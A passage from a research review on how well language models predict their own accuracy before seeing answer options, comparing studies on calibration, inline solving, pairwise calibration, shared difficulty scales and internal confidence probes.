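In all these comparisons, the model gave its confidence and its answer in the same format, so none of them tests whether a model that has seen only the stem can predict if it will answer correctly once it sees the options.

The more recent *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has the same limitation. Models answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four options each, and were then prompted separately to rate their confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The second prompt included the question, the options and the model's own answer, so these ratings don't measure confidence before seeing the options.

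Ackerman also asked some models directly how confident they were that they would get a question right. The printed prompt begins, "I'm going to show you a multiple-choice question", and lists eight confidence ranges from below 5% to above 90%, but it doesn't show whether the options were included with the question. Ackerman compared the replies with the models' choices in the game and didn't use them to measure calibration.

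Chhikara's results give a rough idea of how well a model's confidence without options might predict its accuracy with them. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's average confidence without options was at most about 80%, not far from its 73% accuracy with options. For Llama 3 8B, the corresponding figures are about 86% and 44%. But these models were rating answers they had just written, so their forecasts of multiple-choice accuracy could be quite different. Also, about 40% of GPT-4o's SimpleQA answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong when Chhikara added options, which the averages don't show.

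The Delegate Game could provide a first test without new prompts, because the same models made choices about the same questions in both formats. A researcher could check whether the questions a model kept in the short-answer version were the ones it got right in the multiple-choice baseline test. This would show whether confidence formed without the options also predicts success with them, although in the short-answer version the models would have been deciding whether they could write the answer themselves.

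## How do the results differ between kinds of question?

Models predict their own success better on some kinds of question than on others, but the studies disagree on which kinds. GPT-4o predicted its success better on factual questions than on mathematics, while in Kale's tests the newer GPT-5.4 predicted its success better on mathematics. How well a model predicts its success on mathematics depends heavily on whether it works on the problem before stating its confidence.

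### Facts, law, mathematics and code

Moran and Whiting also ran their 20-reply test on five question sets besides MMLU-Pro. The model still predicts whether it can answer before it tries, but these sets have no list of options to hide. SQuAD again comes without its passages, and MATH (competition problems) and Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) come without their worked solutions. For SciCode, which tests writing scientific Python functions, the prompt includes the task and the tests but not the scientific background. LegalBench has yes-or-no questions about whether a contract excerpt contains a certain type of clause, and the prompt includes the excerpt.

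The table gives the AUROC of each model's yes-rate, next to regressions trained on surface features of the question, of the model's explanation for its yes or no, and of its attempted answer:

| Question set | Model | Own yes-rate | Question | Question and explanation | Question and attempted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.502 | 0.683 | 0.579 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.536 | 0.657 | 0.582 |
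| LegalBench | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.474 | 0.662 | 0.788 | 0.766 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.634 | 0.703 | 0.756 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.564 | 0.619 | 0.754 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.543 | 0.539 | 0.858 |

Only the GPT-4o rows compare different kinds of question using the same model. GPT-4o scored 0.731 on facts (SQuAD) and 0.630 on mathematics (MATH), almost the same as its 0.632 on MMLU-Pro. The sampling error is roughly ±0.03 for SQuAD's 1,000 questions and ±0.05 for the 500 from MATH, so the difference between facts and mathematics is probably real. But Claude 3 Haiku scored only 0.622 on SQuAD, so changing the model made about as much difference as changing from facts to mathematics. The 0.664 on Omni-MATH may therefore be due more to the model, Mistral Medium 3.1, than to the olympiad problems.

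GPT-4o's advantage on SQuAD could come from questions that make no sense without their passage, since it could say no to those without knowing anything about its own memory. If so, those questions don't share obvious features, because the regression on question features scored 0.502, which is chance. On MATH and MMLU-Pro, the same kind of regression did as well as GPT-4o. Factual recall is therefore the only case where GPT-4o's replies clearly contained information that the question's surface features didn't.

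Results also differ a lot between sets of factual questions. Fu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on three sets, using its token confidence that it could answer. The AUROC was 0.60 on WebQuestions, 0.67 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on SelfAware, a wider gap than GPT-4o's between facts and mathematics. SelfAware includes unanswerable questions, which always count as wrong, so a model can raise its AUROC there just by recognizing them.

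Gemini 2.0 Flash's AUROC of 0.474 on LegalBench is indistinguishable from chance. Lucky guesses, which are common on yes/no questions, can't explain a result this low. A model that can answer 40% of the questions, guesses the rest and correctly reports which ones it will guess would still get an AUROC of 0.79. The prompt's wording may be part of the problem. Gemini was asked whether it could answer without seeing a formal definition, so its replies may reflect how familiar the type of clause was, not how hard it would be to find in that contract. Its explanations were more useful than its replies, and adding features of the explanations to the regression raised the AUROC from 0.662 to 0.788.

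For mathematics and code, the attempted answer predicts success much better than the question does. Mistakes in a long calculation or program probably leave signs that simple counts can detect, such as extra length, while mistakes in a factual answer of two or three words leave almost none. The 0.858 on SciCode is uncertain, though. Adding features of the explanation lowered it to 0.731, which suggests that 421 tasks are too few to train the regression reliably.

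The signs that a model will answer incorrectly also differ between kinds of question. Regressions fitted to explanations from one mathematics set also predicted correctness on the other, with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.68, but they did not transfer between mathematics and factual recall.

### Solving the problem while being asked about it

In Moran and Whiting's mathematics tests, some models solved the problem in their explanation before saying whether they could solve it. If such a model is asked whether it can find the number of divisors of 360, it factorizes 360, gets 24 and then says yes.

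Moran and Whiting noticed this inline solving because of an odd result on MATH. They had compared models in pairs, checking whether the model that said yes to a question did better on it than the one that said no. For models of similar accuracy, the link between saying yes and doing better disappeared on every set except MATH. There it was concentrated in pairs where only one model was trained to reason, such as DeepSeek R1 or GPT-5.2. The median correlation in those pairs was 0.129, and pairs of the same type showed no significant link.

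To find out why, they wrote a program that checks each explanation for five features:

- phrases that announce a result, such as "therefore" or "which gives"
- mathematical notation
- words for operations, such as "substitute" or "simplify"
- numbered steps
- a length of more than 120 words

An explanation with at least three of these counts as inline solving. Moran and Whiting report that the reasoning models solved inline on "a strong plurality" of the problems behind the odd result. They chart the rate for each model but don't give the figures, and they call the difference between reasoning-trained and other models "not subtle".

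The program is only a rough way to detect solving, as they acknowledge. They had no labelled examples to test it on, so they adjusted it by reading samples until the split looked reasonable. It would count a long explanation with formulas as solving even if the explanation only named the techniques the problem needs. It would also miss inline solving on factual questions, where the whole solution may be one name. For example, a model that writes "That was Marie Curie, so yes" has answered the question, but its explanation has none of the five features.

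When a model solves the question in its response before predicting whether it will be correct, its "yes" expresses retrospective confidence in an answer it already has. That confidence may predict very well whether the graded answer is correct, because a second attempt will often repeat the first. But it comes too late to save computation by helping decide whether to attempt the question.

A model that solves the problem before forecasting its score still makes the forecast without seeing the options. Solving the problem first may be the best way to predict multiple-choice accuracy from the question stem.

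### Is solving first a fair way to be calibrated?

According to Moran and Whiting, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon and colleagues, 2025) also found that the accuracy of a reasoning model's confidence depends on the computation in its chain of thought, but treated this as a genuine ability to calibrate its confidence.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, measured how much reasoning helps. They gave a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 270 questions, including some from MMLU. They removed the options from the MMLU questions and discarded by hand those that didn't make sense without them. The model stated its confidence along with its answer, so this was retrospective confidence without options. They controlled the length of its reasoning by cutting it off at a limit or by adding the word "Wait" to keep it going.

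| Questions | Reasoning | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual (126) | None | 51% | 0.66 |
| | About 200 tokens | 53% | 0.84 |
| Mathematics (134) | None | 27% | 0.59 |
| | About 200 tokens | 56% | 0.73 |

On mathematics, reasoning doubled the model's accuracy and probably improved its discrimination too, although the sampling error on each AUROC is about ±0.1. More surprisingly, reasoning hardly changed accuracy on factual questions but made the model much better at telling which ones it would get right. This may be because reasoning about a fact can bring up rival answers, such as Cambridge and London, which give the model a reason to lower its confidence.

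Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no stored confidence to report and must explore possible answers first. That is a little too strong, because its AUROC on factual questions was already 0.66 without any reasoning. Their results do suggest that when the model has to state its confidence without reasoning first, it misses much of what it could find out.

Moran and Whiting's main argument against the favorable reading is that when both models in a pair were reasoning-trained, differences in their confidence did not predict which one did better. They say this is expected if both models work out the answer instead of introspecting. But if each model's attempt reliably showed whether it could solve a problem, the model that predicted success should still do better than the one that predicted failure. The result might only mean that two strong models rarely disagree on these problems.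 It is weak evidence that solving first makes a single model's confidence less trustworthy.

Inline solving isn't a problem for a user who only wants to know whether to trust an answer. It does make it harder for researchers to compare models, because one model's score may measure how well it predicts its success before trying the question, while another's may measure how well it judges an answer it has already worked out.

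### Watching a solution unfold

To look more closely at how an attempt changes confidence, Fu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write solutions to 440 MATH problems. They then showed it longer and longer portions of each solution and asked whether it could solve the problem correctly, again measuring token confidence.

| Share of the solution shown | None | 25% | 50% | 75% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
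| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Gap in average confidence between right and wrong solutions | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

Given only the problem, the model predicted its own success only slightly better than chance. Adding the first half of its solution raised the AUROC by just 0.07, and more than half of the total improvement came with the last quarter. A quick judgment of how hard a problem seems, or a sketch of the first steps, may therefore help little in predicting success. The final figure is not a forecast, because by then the model can see its finished solution.

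Fu and colleagues had trained this version of the model to judge whether it could answer trivia questions, and didn't run the same test on a version without that training. In an earlier test in the same paper, the yes/no probabilities also moved towards 0 and 1 as the solution got longer. The AUROC in that test measures how well the early signal predicts the model's final yes or no, not how well it predicts whether the solution is right.

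On factual questions, the trained model's confidence partly reflected familiarity. Fu and colleagues identified 1,149 trivia questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts. Its average confidence was 0.41 when its wrong answers varied and 0.81 when it nearly always gave the same wrong answer, so its confidence did little to distinguish a firm misconception from knowledge.

Text placed before the question had a similar effect. Without any added text, average confidence was 0.60 and accuracy was 41%. Adding related but incorrect sentences raised confidence to 0.77, while accuracy fell to 40%. Unrelated words lowered confidence to 0.18 without lowering accuracy. A list of options is also related and mostly incorrect text, so it could raise confidence in the same way, but Fu and colleagues didn't test this.

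### Forecasting success on code

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, took more care to prevent models from solving the task while estimating their confidence. They showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench. They told each model not to solve the task, warned that failing it later would have serious consequences, and asked it to reply only with its confidence as a percentage. For models that can reason at length before replying, they set the reasoning allowance to zero. Separately, each model wrote the code, which counted as correct only if it passed the tests. The tasks have no options, so the percentages measured prospective confidence in writing an answer from scratch.

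Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. More capable models generally weren't less overconfident or better at telling these tasks apart, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose and the ability to tell tasks apart also seemed to improve. Most of the Claude models were still worse at this, as measured by AUROC, than several of the Llama and GPT models.

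Coding tasks may encourage overconfidence because one error can make a program fail. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the model has a 95% chance of meeting each. If the chances are independent, it will pass all the tests only about 60% of the time, even though each part looks easy. A model that judges the task by how familiar its parts are will tend to overestimate its chance of passing.

Experiencing failure helped the models only partly. In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding tasks in a row, with a notional dollar gained for each success and lost for each failure. Each task had a 50% chance of being one the model could solve. After eight rounds of feedback, every model still estimated its chance of success at above 50% on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit by learning to accept only about half of the offers, but this was mostly because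 it became more cautious. It got no better at picking the tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior.

A third experiment used 499 longer tasks, in which the model tries to fix a reported problem in real software over as many as 70 steps. The model estimated its chance of success after each step. For most models, these estimates did not improve as the work went on, although the evidence from mathematics suggested they would. Only four of the ten models distinguished successes from failures significantly better after finishing than at the first step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, because their confidence gradually rose even on tasks they went on to fail.

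So partial work is not always as informative as it was for Fu and colleagues. Perhaps an incorrect mathematical solution often looks wrong by the end, whereas a software fix can look complete and still fail tests the model hasn't seen.

### What this means for a mixed test

MMLU-Pro includes both questions that need calculation and questions that need recall. A model can work out the answers to many of the physics and engineering questions without seeing the options if it has room to write out its reasoning, but it has to already know the date of a treaty. An average over both kinds of question can hide differences between them.

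Suppose half the questions are calculations, of which a model gets 80% right, and half are recall, of which it gets 40% right. If it predicts that it will get every calculation right and every recall question wrong, its AUROC is 0.71, even though its predictions don't distinguish between questions of the same kind. If it predicts the reverse, its AUROC is 0.29. An effect like this could have raised or lowered GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.632 on MMLU-Pro.

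Newer models will probably predict their own success on MMLU-Pro better than GPT-4o did, if only because they solve more of the calculations while explaining their confidence. Their reported confidence would be more accurate, but that wouldn't be evidence that they know their own abilities better. Barkan and colleagues turned reasoning off and accepted only a percentage. Running the test both that way and with explanations allowed would show how much attempting the question improves the prediction.

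Recall and calculation questions probably also differ in how well a model's confidence without options predicts its accuracy with them. When a model has already solved a calculation, the options mostly let it check its result. When it can't recall a fact, it may still recognize it among the options, as GPT-4o evidently did when its accuracy on SimpleQA doubled after Chhikara added options. A model whose stated confidence reflects what it can recall will therefore tend to underestimate its multiple-choice score more on recall questions than on calculations.

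None of the studies discussed here reports confidence by subject when the options are hidden. Xu and colleagues give separate results for physics, chemistry and biology, but their models could probably see the options. Moran and Whiting pool all 14 MMLU-Pro disciplines. Splitting their 1,000 questions by discipline would leave about 71 in each, with a sampling error of around ±0.13 on each AUROC. Using all 12,032 questions would reduce the error to about ±0.04 for a discipline of average size, which is small enough to detect a gap between law and physics as large as GPT-4o's gap between facts and mathematics.

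## Does a model know itself, or only how hard the question is?

A model that correctly predicts it can answer a question may know something about itself, for example that it is strong on inorganic chemistry. Or it may only recognize that the question is easy, and then its "yes" would predict any other model's success just as well. AUROC can't distinguish these explanations, because a model that ranks questions by general difficulty will score above 0.5 if it tends to get the same questions wrong as other models.

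Comparing two models can separate self-knowledge from a sense of how hard the question is. If models know their own strengths, then when one predicts it will answer correctly and another predicts it won't, the first should do better. Moran and Whiting tested this on MMLU-Pro with the options hidden, in the same pairwise comparison that revealed the inline solving on MATH. The more confident model had only a slight advantage.

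### Boldness and insight

Some models answer yes far more readily than others. Moran and Whiting compared the models' yes-rates across five combinations of prompt and question set, three using MATH and two using SQuAD. The median correlation between combinations was about 0.5, so a model that answers yes unusually often in one tends to do so in the others. However, four of the ten comparisons are between two prompts about the same question set, which weakens the evidence that this tendency carries over to new subjects. The comparison did not include MMLU-Pro.

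The Gemini models tended to answer yes most often, and Moran and Whiting call them the most overconfident family on that basis alone. But a strong model should answer yes more often than a weak one. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had the best F-score on MATH at every weighting of overconfidence against underconfidence, so at least some of its confidence there was probably justified.

A model's boldness, or how often it says it will answer correctly, is separate from how well it can tell which questions it will get right. A model could say yes to 90% of questions and still have excellent insight, if it would have got all of the other 10% wrong. The Delegate Game, in which a model keeps a question or passes it to a teammate, measures the two separately. In the interim report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, Claude models were better at choosing which questions to keep than their general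 capability would suggest, and Gemini models were worse.

Models from the same family differed in how readily they kept questions in the game. Gemini 2.0 Flash passed on too many, while Gemini 2.5 Flash kept too many. Insight also varied within families, with GPT-4.1 showing much less than the older GPT-4o. The interim report suggests that post-training, in which developers turn a raw language model into an assistant, may strengthen or weaken insight. That is plausible, but the evidence is a comparison of 11 models that differ in many other ways.

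### One scale of difficulty

Moran and Whiting used factor analysis to check whether all the models' yes/no replies could come from a single ranking of questions from easy to hard. The method assumes that each model has a hidden level of confidence for every question and replies yes when that level is above the model's threshold.

Suppose Model C replies yes to 80 of 100 questions and Model D replies yes to 40. If their replies were unrelated, both would reply yes to about 32 questions. If all 40 of Model D's questions are also among Model C's 80, their replies fit one ranking with two thresholds. The ordinary correlation between their replies would then be only 0.41, because Model C replies yes much more often, but the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how closely the hidden scales agree, would be 1. To calculate it, a researcher sets each threshold from the model's yes-rate, then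 finds the correlation that would produce the observed number of questions where both models reply yes.

Moran and Whiting did this for every pair of models. They then worked out how much of the variation in hidden confidence a single common scale could explain, and how much a second, unrelated scale could add:

| Question set | Explained by the main scale | Added by a second scale |
|---|---|---|
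| SQuAD (no passages) | 55% | 29% |
| MMLU-Pro (no options) | 48% | 17% |
| SciCode | 37% | 18% |
| LegalBench | 36% | 31% |
| Omni-MATH | 36% | 21% |
| MATH | 25% | 12% |

The paper concludes that on factual and legal questions, models share one scale of difficulty and differ mainly in their thresholds. The MMLU-Pro figures support this fairly well, although a single scale leaves about half of the variation unexplained. The LegalBench figures support it only weakly, because a second scale explains nearly as much of the variation as the main one.

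Moran and Whiting argue that the second scale is partly an artifact. When a model answers yes to nearly every question, its answers give little information about how it ranks the questions, so its correlations with other models are noisy, and some of that noise can look like another scale. Consistent with this explanation, models with extreme yes-rates tended to follow the main scale less closely. But this doesn't show how much of the remaining variation is noise and how much is real differences between models. The method's assumptions did not hold for mathematics and code, and Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

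The models' accuracy on factual questions also fits mostly on one scale, which explains about 68% of the variation on SQuAD. If models largely fail on the same questions, good forecasts from different models should look alike. A shared confidence scale is therefore a problem only if it doesn't match the accuracy scale.

On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between the two scales was 0.376 over all questions. It fell to 0.189 on questions where models disagreed, defined as those where 10% to 90% of models said yes and 10% to 90% answered correctly. The models' shared sense of difficulty therefore explains about 14% of the variation in the accuracy scale over all questions, but less than 4% on those where models disagreed. Moran and Whiting infer that the scales agree mostly on questions that nearly all models get right or nearly all get wrong.

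Some of this drop is expected, because leaving out extreme cases lowers almost any correlation. By the standard formula for this effect, halving the spread of one scale would lower a correlation of 0.376 to about 0.2. The removed questions also probably include many stems that can't be answered without their options, which raise the correlation if most models decline them and then get them wrong.

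The correlation was −0.312 for the counterfactual prompt. Selection might explain the negative sign. Models get this prompt only after a correct answer, so the models that get it on hard questions are mostly strong ones. If strong models say yes more readily, hard questions will have higher yes-rates than easy ones, even if every model's confidence falls as questions get harder.

### When two models disagree

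Moran and Whiting call their comparison of two models pairwise calibration. Suppose Claude predicts that it can name element 74 and Gemini predicts that it can't. If only Claude gets it right, the question counts as evidence for self-knowledge, and if only Gemini does, it counts against. If both are right or both are wrong, it counts neither way. Kendall's τ summarizes the results across questions. It is 1 if differences in confidence match differences in performance perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

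The average τ was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH. Moran and Whiting chart the MMLU-Pro results but don't give the average.

A τ of 0.037 is small. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Both are right on 450, and each is right alone on another 150. Suppose also that each model predicts it will be right on 150 questions where the other predicts it will be wrong. On those 300 questions, a τ of 0.037 means the more confident model would do better on about 51, worse on about 39, and equally well on the other 210. If confidence were unrelated to which model did better, the split would be 45 to 45.

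The reason τ can be so low even when each model's confidence predicts its own accuracy is easiest to see with covariances, which measure how far two quantities rise and fall together. Let $c$ be a model's confidence on a question and $y$ its grade:

$$\text{cov}(c_A - c_B,\; y_A - y_B) = \underbrace{\text{cov}(c_A, y_A) + \text{cov}(c_B, y_B)}_{\text{predicting itself}} - \underbrace{\bigl[\text{cov}(c_A, y_B) + \text{cov}(c_B, y_A)\bigr]}_{\text{predicting the other model}}$$

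If each model's confidence predicts the other's results as well as its own, the two parts cancel.

Moran and Whiting also compared the real τ with the τ they got after shuffling the questions separately for each model. Shuffling preserves each model's link between confidence and accuracy but pairs the models on unrelated questions, which removes the part of the formula about predicting the other model. On every set except MATH, the real τ was significantly lower than the shuffled one, and they conclude that almost all of the models' ability to predict their success is shared.

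This comparison alone doesn't justify "almost all". Suppose two models each get half the questions right, with a correlation of 0.6 between their results. Each correctly predicts its own result 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the other model's. These models have real self-knowledge, yet the correlation between their difference in confidence and their difference in performance would be 0.43, lower than the 0.60 after shuffling. The real values are better evidence for Moran and Whiting's conclusion because they are so close to zero and shrink further when the models are equally accurate.

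### Why equal accuracy matters

Two models can have perfect pairwise calibration without special knowledge of their own strengths and weaknesses. Suppose 100 questions are ranked from easiest to hardest. A strong model correctly predicts that it can answer only the first 80, and a weak model correctly predicts that it can answer only the first 40. On questions 41 to 80, only the strong model predicts success and only the strong model succeeds, so τ is 1. These predictions require only the shared ranking and a rough estimate of each model's overall ability.

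If both models can answer the first 60 questions and predict that they will, this method never produces a disagreement. When equally accurate models differ in confidence, the difference can predict which one will answer correctly only if it reflects something specific to each model.

This is why it matters that τ fell towards zero on MMLU-Pro and every other set except MATH as Moran and Whiting narrowed the allowed gap in accuracy. Narrowing the gap also left fewer pairs of models, so the test could have missed a small amount of self-knowledge. Equally accurate models may also have similar training, and so fewer differences for either to know about.

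The consensus of all the models points the same way. Besides matching GPT-4o's own yes-rate on MMLU-Pro, it did better than the representative model itself on every other question set:

| Question set | Model | AUROC of its own yes-rate | AUROC of the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| LegalBench | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
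| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |

But the consensus has an advantage because averaging many models cancels out their individual errors, while asking one model 20 times only cancels out the randomness in its replies. A model could predict its own results better than any single other model does and still do worse than the average of them all. Using one other model's yes-rate to predict each model's results would be a fairer test.

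### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict which MMLU questions it would answer correctly, then trained Qwen2.5 7B, a model from a different developer, to predict Llama's results. Each learned from about 10,000 graded examples and was tested on about 3,500 other questions. If Llama had private information about its own abilities, it should have predicted its results better than Qwen did.

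Llama predicted its own results correctly 69.35% of the time, and Qwen did so 69.0% of the time. Neither figure is impressive, because Llama gets about 66% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would be right equally often.

The predictor probably saw the options in this test. Its prompt included the prompt that Llama received, but not Llama's answer. Xiao and colleagues don't print Llama's prompt, but it must have listed the options because Llama had to choose A, B, C or D. The predictions are token confidence rather than verbalised confidence, because they came from the probability the predictor assigned to "yes".

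Testing every combination of predictor and target shows whether predicting oneself is an advantage:

| Predictor | Target | Correct predictions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 69.4% | 0.728 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | 69.0% | 0.703 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | 73.1% | 0.737 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 73.7% | 0.720 |

By AUROC, Llama was slightly better than Qwen at predicting whether Llama would answer correctly. But it was also better than Qwen at predicting Qwen, so it may just be the better predictor. In accuracy, each model had an advantage of about half a point when predicting itself. That is too small to be strong evidence of self-knowledge, since Qwen's accuracy at predicting itself differs by nearly a point between two of the paper's tables. In another pairing, Qwen3 8B was better than Qwen2.5 7B at predicting both models.

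When the predictor was also given the target model's answer, the model with more subject knowledge did better. Qwen2.5 7B, which scored higher than Llama on MMLU, classified Llama's answers as right or wrong with 75.1% accuracy, compared with 73.0% when Llama classified its own.

Xiao and colleagues also trained a single Qwen3 8B predictor on the results of eight models. Without seeing the answers, it predicted Llama's results with an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.735 for a predictor trained on Llama's results alone. The combined predictor had more training examples, but most were about other models, so the improvement suggests that the models often fail on the same questions.

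In a version where the prompt included the answer letter, removing the target model's name lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3% but AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. This would make sense if the predictor used the name mainly to estimate how strong the model was overall, and not to rank the questions.

These experiments used small models, and training on graded examples might teach a model to rely on features of the question even if it had some private signal. But the training rewarded correct predictions, so a strong private signal should have given the models more of an advantage.

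A model may also have less of a stable "self" to know than one would expect. Xiao and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a compressed version that stores its weights less precisely. The two had almost the same overall accuracy, 65.6% and 64.8%, but on 20% of the questions one was right and the other wrong. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3 8B changed the result on 15% of questions, and changing the temperature of Qwen2.5 7B changed it on 9%. A model's input usually doesn't include these settings, so the best it could do on questions that depend on them is to report middling confidence.

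### Evidence for some self-knowledge

Ackerman's results from the Delegate Game suggest that models have some information about themselves. If models used only obvious signs of difficulty, controlling for those signs should remove the link between the questions a model keeps and the ones it can answer. Ackerman controlled for question length, the share of characters that aren't letters, and the subject or topic, as well as experts' difficulty ratings for GPQA and the type of answer required for SimpleQA. For models that return token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would answer correctly.

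A significant link remained for many models. In the interim report, which used a similar analysis with fewer controls, it remained on all four question sets for Grok 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek. The links were weak, and few of the 17 models in the later paper showed one on every set.

Ackerman also measured how evenly each model spread its token probabilities over the options in the baseline test. For the best model, this measure of uncertainty correlated at nearly 0.5 with its choices in the game, after the same controls. The choices seem to reflect how unsure the model itself was, at least when it could see the options.

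Models also used signs of difficulty badly. Of the features that significantly predicted when a model would pass on a question, nearly 30% were associated with higher accuracy. For example, several models passed more often on factual questions with numerical answers, despite scoring above their average on them. They seem to have relied on a general idea of what is hard, even where it didn't match their own results.

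When Ackerman asked models to state their confidence directly, most models' answers followed the signs of difficulty more closely, and their own uncertainty less closely, than their choices in the game did. Moran and Whiting's yes/no prompt also requires a direct statement, so it may miss some self-knowledge that models can use when they have to act on it.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because they control for different things. Ackerman controlled for what a person might notice about a question and for how hard the model thought people would find it. Moran and Whiting compared equally accurate models, which removes whatever the models have in common. A question about the year a minor sculptor died may look no harder than one about a famous sculptor, but most models will miss it because few web pages mention the date. A model that passes on that question could be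 responding to difficulty that all language models share, which Ackerman's controls would not remove. According to the interim report, unknown factors of this sort could account for part of the link.

Ackerman's data could help distinguish self-knowledge from a sense of question difficulty, because many models answered the same questions. An analysis could control for how hard each question is for language models in general by including the share of the other models that got it right. If a model's choices still predicted its own results, the case for self-knowledge would be much stronger.

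### What a shared sense of difficulty is good for

Declining to answer and choosing between models require different kinds of knowledge. To decline questions it will probably miss, a model only has to rank questions well by difficulty. Its prediction that it will miss a question is useful even if other models would miss it too. Knowing which questions are hard for models in general is also enough to flag questions for human review, and it could let a cheap model screen questions for an expensive one.

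Stated confidence barely helps in choosing between equally good models. In the example with 1,000 questions, at least one model is right on 750, so a system that always chose the right model would score 75%. Choosing at random would score 60%, and following the more confident model would score about 60.6% at a τ of 0.037. Weighting several models' votes by their stated confidence has the same problem, because the extra weight would go mainly to the models that most readily predict they will be correct.

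A shared signal will also tend to miss weaknesses peculiar to one model. If compression damages a model's algebra, its confidence may stay at the level that was right for the original model. A shared signal also cannot detect misconceptions that models have in common, because they will all confidently predict success on a question that looks easy.

A predictor applied to a different kind of question can become less well calibrated even if it still ranks answers well. The combined predictor that Xiao and colleagues trained on MMLU ranked Llama's TriviaQA answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA did (AUROC 0.896 against 0.895), but its ECE was 0.105 instead of 0.023. Adjusting its probabilities using 5% of the TriviaQA data lowered its ECE to 0.031. This predictor scored answers after they were given, but a forecast from the stem alone could have the same problem. A model might rank stems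 correctly and still need graded examples to learn how much a list of options will raise its score.

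## Can training or internal signals give better advance confidence?

A model's advance confidence could be unreliable because the model lacks the information to predict which questions it will get right, or because it has that information but fails to express it in the number or word it states. The second problem would be easier to fix, because developers could read the information from inside the model or train the model to report it.

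Developers can inspect the calculations inside an open model. The model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called its hidden state. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned from graded examples and adds up the results to get one score, such as the probability that the model will answer correctly.

### The probability that "I know"

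The idea of training a model to make this prediction goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), which introduced P(IK), the probability that "I know". The prediction is about the question, not any proposed answer. According to *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudever, 2026), Kadavath and colleagues got better results from a probe than from training the model to write out its prediction. P(IK) was therefore a trained score rather than verbalised confidence.

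Training a predictor requires a target for each question. A single graded answer is a noisy target, because a model may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Sampling many answers and taking the share that are correct gives a better estimate of the model's chance of success, $P$. In principle, both targets teach the same prediction. If the predictor outputs $p$ and its penalty is the squared distance from a single grade $y$, the average penalty is

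$$E[(p-y)^2] = (p-P)^2 + P(1-P)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $p$, so the best prediction is $P$ either way. More samples per question reduce the noise but don't change what the predictor should learn.

### Reading a yes before the model writes it

*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) introduces Internal Confidence, a measure calculated from a model's layers without any training or text generation. The prompt asks the model to reply only "Yes" or "No" on whether it is capable of answering the question. The usual token confidence would be the probability of "Yes" at the last layer. Chen and colleagues also calculate this probability from the hidden states of earlier layers and nearby tokens, then take a weighted average that favors the last layer and the last token.

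They tested three models on TriviaQA, SciQ and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. SciQ questions normally come with options, but the models gave short answers here and apparently saw only the stems. These are the AUROCs:

| Model | Signal | TriviaQA | SciQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | Last layer only | 0.649 | 0.613 | 0.533 |
| | Internal Confidence | 0.647 | 0.607 | 0.539 |
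| Llama 3.1 8B | Last layer only | 0.554 | 0.584 | 0.526 |
| | Internal Confidence | 0.687 | 0.581 | 0.657 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Last layer only | 0.678 | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| | Internal Confidence | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.668 |

Chen and colleagues didn't compare their method with verbalised confidence. Their closest comparison is with the last layer, which determines whether the model would write "Yes" or "No". The written reply doesn't show how strongly the model favoured that answer, so it would usually rank questions no better than the last-layer probability does.

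Llama and Qwen therefore seem to lose some useful information before they reply. The method doesn't learn from graded examples, so they can't explain the gains in the table. But Phi didn't improve on any of the three sets, and on SciQ, the set closest to multiple-choice stems, only Qwen improved, by a small amount.

The effect on calibration was also mixed. Averaged over the three sets, ECE fell from 0.224 to 0.151 for Llama but rose from 0.075 to 0.127 for Phi, although Chen and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent.

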